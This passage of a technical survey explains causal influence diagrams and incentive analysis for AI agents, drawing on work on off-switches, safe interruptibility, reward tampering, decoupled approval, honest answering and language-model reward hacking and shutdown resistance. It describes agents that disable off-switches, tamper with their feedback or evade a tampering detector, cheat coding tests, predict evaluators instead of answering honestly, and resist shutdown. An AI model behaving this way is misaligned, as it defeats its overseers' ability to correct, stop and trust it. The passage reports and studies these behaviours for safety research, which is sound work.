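3. Repeat it after cutting off D's effects instead. If the response disappears, D was adapting for the sake of its consequences.

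If an arrow passes all three steps, D is a decision node and X is a utility node.

In one example, a mouse on ice can go left or right, but it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. If the cheese is instead on the right only 10% of the time, these probabilities swap and the mouse learns to go left. It also learns to go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite to the one it chose. But if the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice. Its position is therefore a means to its utility, which is getting the cheese.

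The same procedure works on the stop-button example. If the supervisor's chance of pressing the button falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the machine leaves the button alone instead of disabling it, so its policy responds to the button's mechanism. If the output were 10 whether or not anyone pressed the button, the machine would leave it alone at both probabilities. The button therefore counts as a chance node that matters only through the output.

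Separating mechanisms from events also clarifies an earlier diagram of an agent whose actions a human can override. That diagram had an information link from the override to the agent's policy, which could suggest that the agent sees each override before it acts. In the version by Kenton and colleagues, the agent cannot see the override, but its policy can adapt to the human's rule for overriding it.

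### How far the experiment settles disputes

In 2019, Paul Christiano privately questioned the path test, citing a common type of reinforcement learning system in which an actor chooses an action and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. The action affects the state, which determines the reward. If a modeler draws the critic as the only agent and the actor's choice as a chance node, the critic's estimates have a path to its accuracy score that bypasses the state and the reward. The test therefore finds no incentive to control either, even though the system as a whole plainly acts to influence both.

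The experiment reveals the mistake, because the actor's policy adapts to the critic's. The correct diagram has two agents, so the single-agent definition of an instrumental control incentive does not apply to it. Kenton and colleagues leave a multi-agent definition to future work, but they also offer a coarser diagram that shows the system as one agent and includes the expected incentives on the state and the reward. The finer diagram revealed more in the gridworld, but this example shows that adding detail does not always help.

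Someone must choose the variables before the experiment can start, and its labels depend on that choice. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its readings.

| Variables in the diagram | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | blueprint | correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | thermometer | correctness |
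| Blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

Each version is a reasonable description. Likewise, if a modeler left the utility out of the stop-button diagram, the experiment would lead them to label the task output as the machine's utility.

Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables so that it is clear how to measure and change each one, and so that no value of one variable logically rules out a value of another. Applying the first requirement would reveal the ambiguity in Holtman's terminal, because changing the signal and moving the metal are different interventions.

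The experiment provably finds the right diagram under five assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can set each mechanism freely. Another assumption is that agents don't share a utility, which excludes cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. There, the experiment would wrongly classify the human and the robot as a single agent.

The analyst also chooses what counts as the system. An existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known this would happen. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when the system includes the process that created it.

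In the comments on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which introduced the paper, Carey argued that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them. To apply the definition to a physical system, one must already know what counts as a policy, and it is unclear whether a spinal reflex does. Everitt answered that a reflex inherits its agency from evolution, and that observing a system over many repetitions gives a natural way to separate mechanisms from events. Everitt also said that the work's main value is conceptual, and that it hardly matters whether practical algorithms exist. That makes the experiment more useful for exposing a bad diagram in a thought experiment than for auditing a real system.

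### Later work on graphs and agents

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, one can recover from optimal behavior the part of almost any causal influence diagram that contains every variable with a path to the utility, along with the probabilities. The proof works by mixing two environments in varying proportions and finding the point at which the best decision changes.

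In the stop-button example, suppose an observer knows the rewards but not how often the supervisor intends to press. The observer prevents the supervisor from pressing in a known share of cases, and the machine adapts its policy to that share. It switches from disabling the button to leaving it alone when the share passes 75%. The two options are equally good when the overall chance of a press is 0.1, so the supervisor must intend to press in 0.1 / 0.25 = 40% of the 25% of cases that remain. This method requires optimal behavior in every altered environment, but Carey points out that real AI systems cannot respond appropriately to every change.

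Evidence that a system pursues an objective does not show that the objective is the system's own. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency more strictly, as behavior driven by an objective that belongs to the system. If experimenters give a language model an objective and the model deceives someone to achieve it, the objective may have come entirely from outside the model. According to the paper, no known experiment establishes a model's agency from deceptive behavior.

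Other research examines when a coarse causal model validly summarizes a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) builds on definitions that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019. Roughly, making a change in the detailed model and then summarizing the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the summary. This test can detect a merged node that gives wrong predictions. The gridworld's single state node would pass because it contains everything needed to predict the reward, but it would still hide the tampering.

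## From the diagram to a trained system

The path test predicts an agent's behavior only if the agent maximizes the utility in the diagram. Developers can't directly give a trained system that utility. They choose a learning algorithm and a source of feedback, and the resulting system may respond to paths other than the ones they drew, or pursue a different goal.

### Interruptions that a learner ignores

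*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. The designers want it to go out. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, and the robot earns 0. Trips outside earn at most 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from its total reward will stay indoors.

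Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy rather than an event in its environment. The robot learns a policy π, and its operators impose another policy πᴵ, such as standing still, when they interrupt it. When someone presses the button, the robot follows πᴵ with probability θ and π otherwise. During training, θ starts below 1, because the robot must sometimes experience what would have happened without the interruption, and then rises toward 1. The policy π is safely interruptible if it still converges to the policy that would be best with no further interruptions.

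Whether it converges depends on one term in the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate toward a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state, s′
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next

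Here r is the reward for the step, and γ is a discount on later rewards. If a supervisor replaces the next action, the replacement enters Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible by drawing a′ from the agent's own policy, even when a supervisor has imposed a different action.

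In the stop-button example, suppose the machine first decides whether to disable the button and then works, and a press replaces "work" with "stop". Without discounting, Q-learning learns values of 10 for leaving the button alone and 9 for disabling it. Sarsa learns values of 6 and 9, so it disables the button. Q-learning's values match those from Holtman's edited plan, although nobody has deleted an arrow from the diagram. But if a press cuts the power instead, the machine's action is still "work", and that action produces no output. Both algorithms then learn values of 6 and 9, and both disable the button.

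### One environment, several diagrams

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to any process that changes an agent's actions. It adds to the Markov decision process a function P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. This function can represent interruptions, filters that block dangerous actions, damaged motors, and supervisors who inspect the whole policy before letting the agent proceed.

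They then work out which diagram each algorithm optimizes and look for two incentives. An agent may steer toward states where modifications constrain it less, for instance by disabling an off-switch. It may also shape its policy to avoid triggering modifications.

Evolution strategies, which vary a policy and keep whatever scores best, optimize for the actual environment, so their diagram admits both incentives. Q-learning and the repaired version of Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, optimize as if nobody modified the actions, so their diagram admits neither incentive. The original, Empirical Sarsa, accounts for later modifications but not for modification of the present action, so its diagram admits only the first incentive. All four algorithms train in the same environment, so a modeler who drew only that environment would expect them to behave alike.

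In one experiment, the agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality. In either place, it can exploit a flaw in the reward. Doing the job without exploiting it earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting it earns 1 more. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the job and the agent receives a reward of −3. Two other experiments use small gridworlds. In one, the agent can disable an off-switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random.

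| Algorithm | Choice under supervision | Usual reward | Disables off-switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | reality, tries to exploit the flaw | −3 | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | reality, tries to exploit the flaw | −3 | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation, exploits the flaw | 1 | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | reality, passes the check and exploits the flaw | 3 | yes | no |

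Each algorithm's results under supervision were the same in all 100 of its training runs. None of the algorithms learned to do honest work in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the two lowest-scoring algorithms are arguably the most desirable, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

The whisky results show that an agent that disregards interruptions also disregards damage to itself. A designer can handle both cases correctly by presenting the whisky's effect to the learner as a change in the world and the interruption as a change in its action, but must classify the events in advance. The convergence proofs apply only to algorithms that store their estimates in a table and try every action in every state infinitely often. Even in the small off-switch gridworld, individual runs of Virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies, probably because the learning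 rate was fixed.

### Feedback that the agent can reach

In those experiments, the agents could not alter the reward signal itself. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which agents can. An agent walks around collecting apples and gets all its feedback through objects in the same world, usually a pair of blocks. The feedback system sets the distance between the blocks to represent a number, and the agent learns from the distance it then reads, so it can change its feedback by pushing a block.

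Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used this world to test a remedy. Their agent learns from an overseer's approval of single actions, as in MONA. At each step, it draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one of them and asks for approval of the other, and only the answer to that question changes the policy. If k is the action it asks about, the feedback it reads is

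δ(s, k) + c(s′)

where δ is the overseer's real approval and c(s′) is the distortion in the state that the agent has reached. The distortion depends on the action taken, but not on k.

Suppose the overseer's approval is 1 for picking up an apple and 0 for pushing a block, but pushing the block also adds 20 to the approval reading the agent receives. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it receives 1 for picking up an apple and 20 for pushing, so it learns to push. Now suppose the agent takes each action half the time and asks about an action chosen independently. Pushes then add an average of 10 to the reading for either action. Picking up an apple averages 11 and pushing averages 10, so the agent learns to pick up apples.

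In the main task, small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed by more than 10 from the number written.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
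| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without a correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without using a table or network of value estimates to choose actions. The last row is the baseline, an agent whose feedback was out of reach. It still disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so decoupled approval's matching 6% is about the best result the test can show. Approval alone also helped a lot. These agents tampered when their route to the apples brought them near a block, but they didn't seek blocks out.

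The detector did badly for a different reason. It had caught all the tampering by an earlier agent, but an agent trained against its penalty learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes. There was still a path from the agent's action through the blocks to the reward, and the penalty deterred the agent from using it only as long as the detector worked.

Decoupling leaves that path in the world too. The protection comes from the learning rule, which credits the feedback to an action other than the one that may have distorted it. The learning rule also matters in the two decoupled Q-learning rows, which differ in whether they correct for the agent asking about some actions more often than others. The overseer gives feedback in the same way in both versions, yet they can settle on different policies, and Uesato and colleagues found a case where the uncorrected version settles on tampering.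 They conclude that one cannot infer an algorithm's utility from its feedback alone.

The proof assumes accurate approval and a distortion that affects all questions equally. In the example, if pushing a block added 20 only to answers about pushing, pushing would score 10 and apples 1, so decoupling would fail. The experiments also computed approval from a network trained on the true reward, which nobody has for a real task.

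In a more recent experiment, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gave small reinforcement learning agents an additional internal reward and tested them on a task with a locked door. All 20 training runs solved it. When the agents also had a reset action that let them tamper with the internal reward, only 4 of 20 runs did. Yet late in training, these agents used the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choices. The diagram correctly shows a path for tampering, but the drop in solved runs is much better evidence of harm than how often the agents used the reset.

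### A goal that differs from the training reward

The learning algorithm can optimize the right feedback and still produce a system with the wrong goal. The forum reader who criticized counterfactual oracles in 2019 also raised this objection. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues had written that agents, once in use, appear to optimize the reward function from training. The reader replied that a trained agent's behavior often suggests a different objective. Everitt called this a fair point and said the team should probably weaken the claim.

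In a standard example, researchers trained an agent in the video game CoinRun to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. A diagram with "coin collected" as its utility node would describe the training correctly but misrepresent the trained agent.

The same thing could happen to a remedy. Suppose developers give the stop-button machine a compensating reward of exactly 10 for a press, but nobody ever presses the button during training. Leaving the button alone is the best choice with or without the compensation, so a machine that has learned to pursue only output passes every test. Once a supervisor starts to press the button 40% of the time, the machine disables it, even though the developers calculated the compensation correctly.

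Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to look for an agent's goals in its behavior. They define intention by asking why an agent chose one policy, π, over an alternative, π̂. Let Y be one or more outcomes, and guarantee that they turn out under π̂ as they would have under π. The agent intended them if

E(U | π) ≤ E( U[Y_π] | π̂ )

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. In other words, the alternative becomes at least as good once it secures the same outcomes. The full definition also picks out the particular circumstances in which the agent intended them.

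The definition reverses the substitution used for an instrumental control incentive. That substitution keeps the decision and changes the variable's value. The graph test is the same for both, but the results can differ.

In the original stop-button example, the machine disables the button and earns 9. If the button were sure to stay unpressed anyway, leaving it alone would earn 10. The machine therefore intends to keep the button unpressed in the cases where the supervisor would have pressed it. In the earlier variant, where the supervisor presses the button only one time in twenty, the machine leaves it alone and expects 9.5. It still has an instrumental control incentive on the button, but it doesn't leave the button alone in order to influence it. If the button behaved just as it does now whatever the machine did, disabling or pressing it would each earn 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, so the machine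 would still leave it alone.

Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that doesn't require knowing the utility. It involves guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the system changes its behavior. The original CoinRun agent kept running to the end when researchers put the coin in front of it, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behavior. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course. The two versions agree if the system responds optimally to every change and departs from its policy only for a strict gain.

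This test of intent works only if the change to the prompt guarantees the outcome and does nothing else, which is a lot to assume about a language model. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 advised calling for help and not self-treating. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get the user medical help. In another test, GPT-4 translated a dangerous set of instructions, but refused when the user claimed to know the contents already. The added claim may have alerted the model to what it was translating. That seems at least as likely as what the definition implies if taken literally, which is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user something dangerous.

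### Honest answers and predictions of the evaluator

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Everitt, 2026) states the problem of learned goals as a theorem about these diagrams. The paper is about how to train a system to report what it believes, including about facts that its developers can't check.

In one of their examples, a system learns to say whether computer code is correct, and an engineer evaluates its answers. The diagram has a chance node for whether the code is correct, a decision node for the system's answer and another node for the engineer's evaluation. The utility depends on the answer and the evaluation. If the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples, an honest system and one that predicts the engineer's verdict give the same answers and earn the same reward. The two systems give different answers when the code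 has errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. They prove two results about agents that choose an optimal policy after every relevant change in their environment:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent predicts the evaluator instead of answering honestly.
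- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that predicts the evaluator.

The second result assumes that the training method doesn't favor any agent over others that do equally well in training. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, and it is only that a dishonest agent is possible, not that one is likely. Real training methods favor some solutions over others, though nobody can yet reliably say which. Developers could also try to tell honest and dishonest agents apart by looking inside the system, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

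Both results assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and that the agent makes no mistakes about what it observes. The first result also requires that the diagram has one decision and one utility, that some change in the environment would change the best policy, and that the answer affects no other variable that influences the utility. The last condition excludes self-fulfilling prophecies, among other things. Under these conditions, the result holds for almost all diagrams.

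The theorem limits what any diagram of training can establish. The diagram's utility node represents how developers score answers, but two agents with different goals can both get a perfect score.

### Language models under test

MONA's experiments are probably the best evidence that an incentive analysis can predict what a language model will learn, because removing later rewards from the objective also removed the two-step reward hacks. Other recent work shows behavior that the diagram's arrows don't explain.

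Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, studied reward hacking on difficult or impossible coding tasks. They used everyday stories, none of which involved cheating, to find a pattern of internal activity that represents a task going badly. The pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated in all three models, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. On the coding tasks, it rose over the turns before a model cheated.

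A diagram of the task would have shown that cheating was possible, because there is a path from the model's actions to the test results that doesn't require solving the problem. Adding numbers to the diagram would also suggest when to expect cheating. Suppose passing the tests is worth 1, a cheat passes 90% of the time, and training against cheating lowers the value of cheating by 0.3. Cheating is then worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on average, so the model would work honestly on a task it can solve 80% of the time and cheat on one it can solve 10% of the time.

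Subtracting a moderate amount of the pattern from Qwen's internal activity reduced cheating, even though the task and its tests were unchanged. The reduction was larger than when patterns for desperation or for the task being impossible were subtracted. Neither the arrows nor the numbers above would have predicted this. Subtracting more of the pattern made the model read failing tests as passing, which a diagram can at least represent as a fault in the information the agent uses to decide. The pattern's link to cheating also varied between models. In GPT-OSS, the pattern distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure, so it would be a poor way to detect cheating on its own.

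Some training methods do remove a path. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines how models change when reinforcement learning rewards misbehavior. For comparison, it also trains models on bug-fixing tasks in which the original tests and their settings are restored before grading, so editing the tests can't raise the score. In a diagram, this deletes the arrow from the model's edits to the tests that determine its reward. An incentive analysis would predict that this training gives the model no reason to edit the tests. The analysis wouldn't rule out code that passes the tests without fixing the bug, because the path from the code to the test results has to stay.

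Shutdown is harder to analyze because the test may have no obvious utility. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) checks whether fine-tuned language models resist being switched off. Some prompts press the model to agree that it doesn't object to being shut down that night. A judge then gives each reply one of four labels based on what the reply tries to do about the shutdown, not on how polite or sentimental it is.

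If a model's training rewarded only the quality of single replies, its diagram has no path from a later shutdown to the reward, so by the path test it has no incentive to resist. Resistance would have to come from something else the model picked up in training, such as the way people and fictional machines talk about being switched off. For an agent partway through a long task, the path D → B → W → U from the stop-button example gives a possible reason to resist. The two models might write the same reply, but Ward and colleagues' test could help tell them apart. A model that resists only to finish its task should stop resisting once it learns that another system will finish the task anyway.
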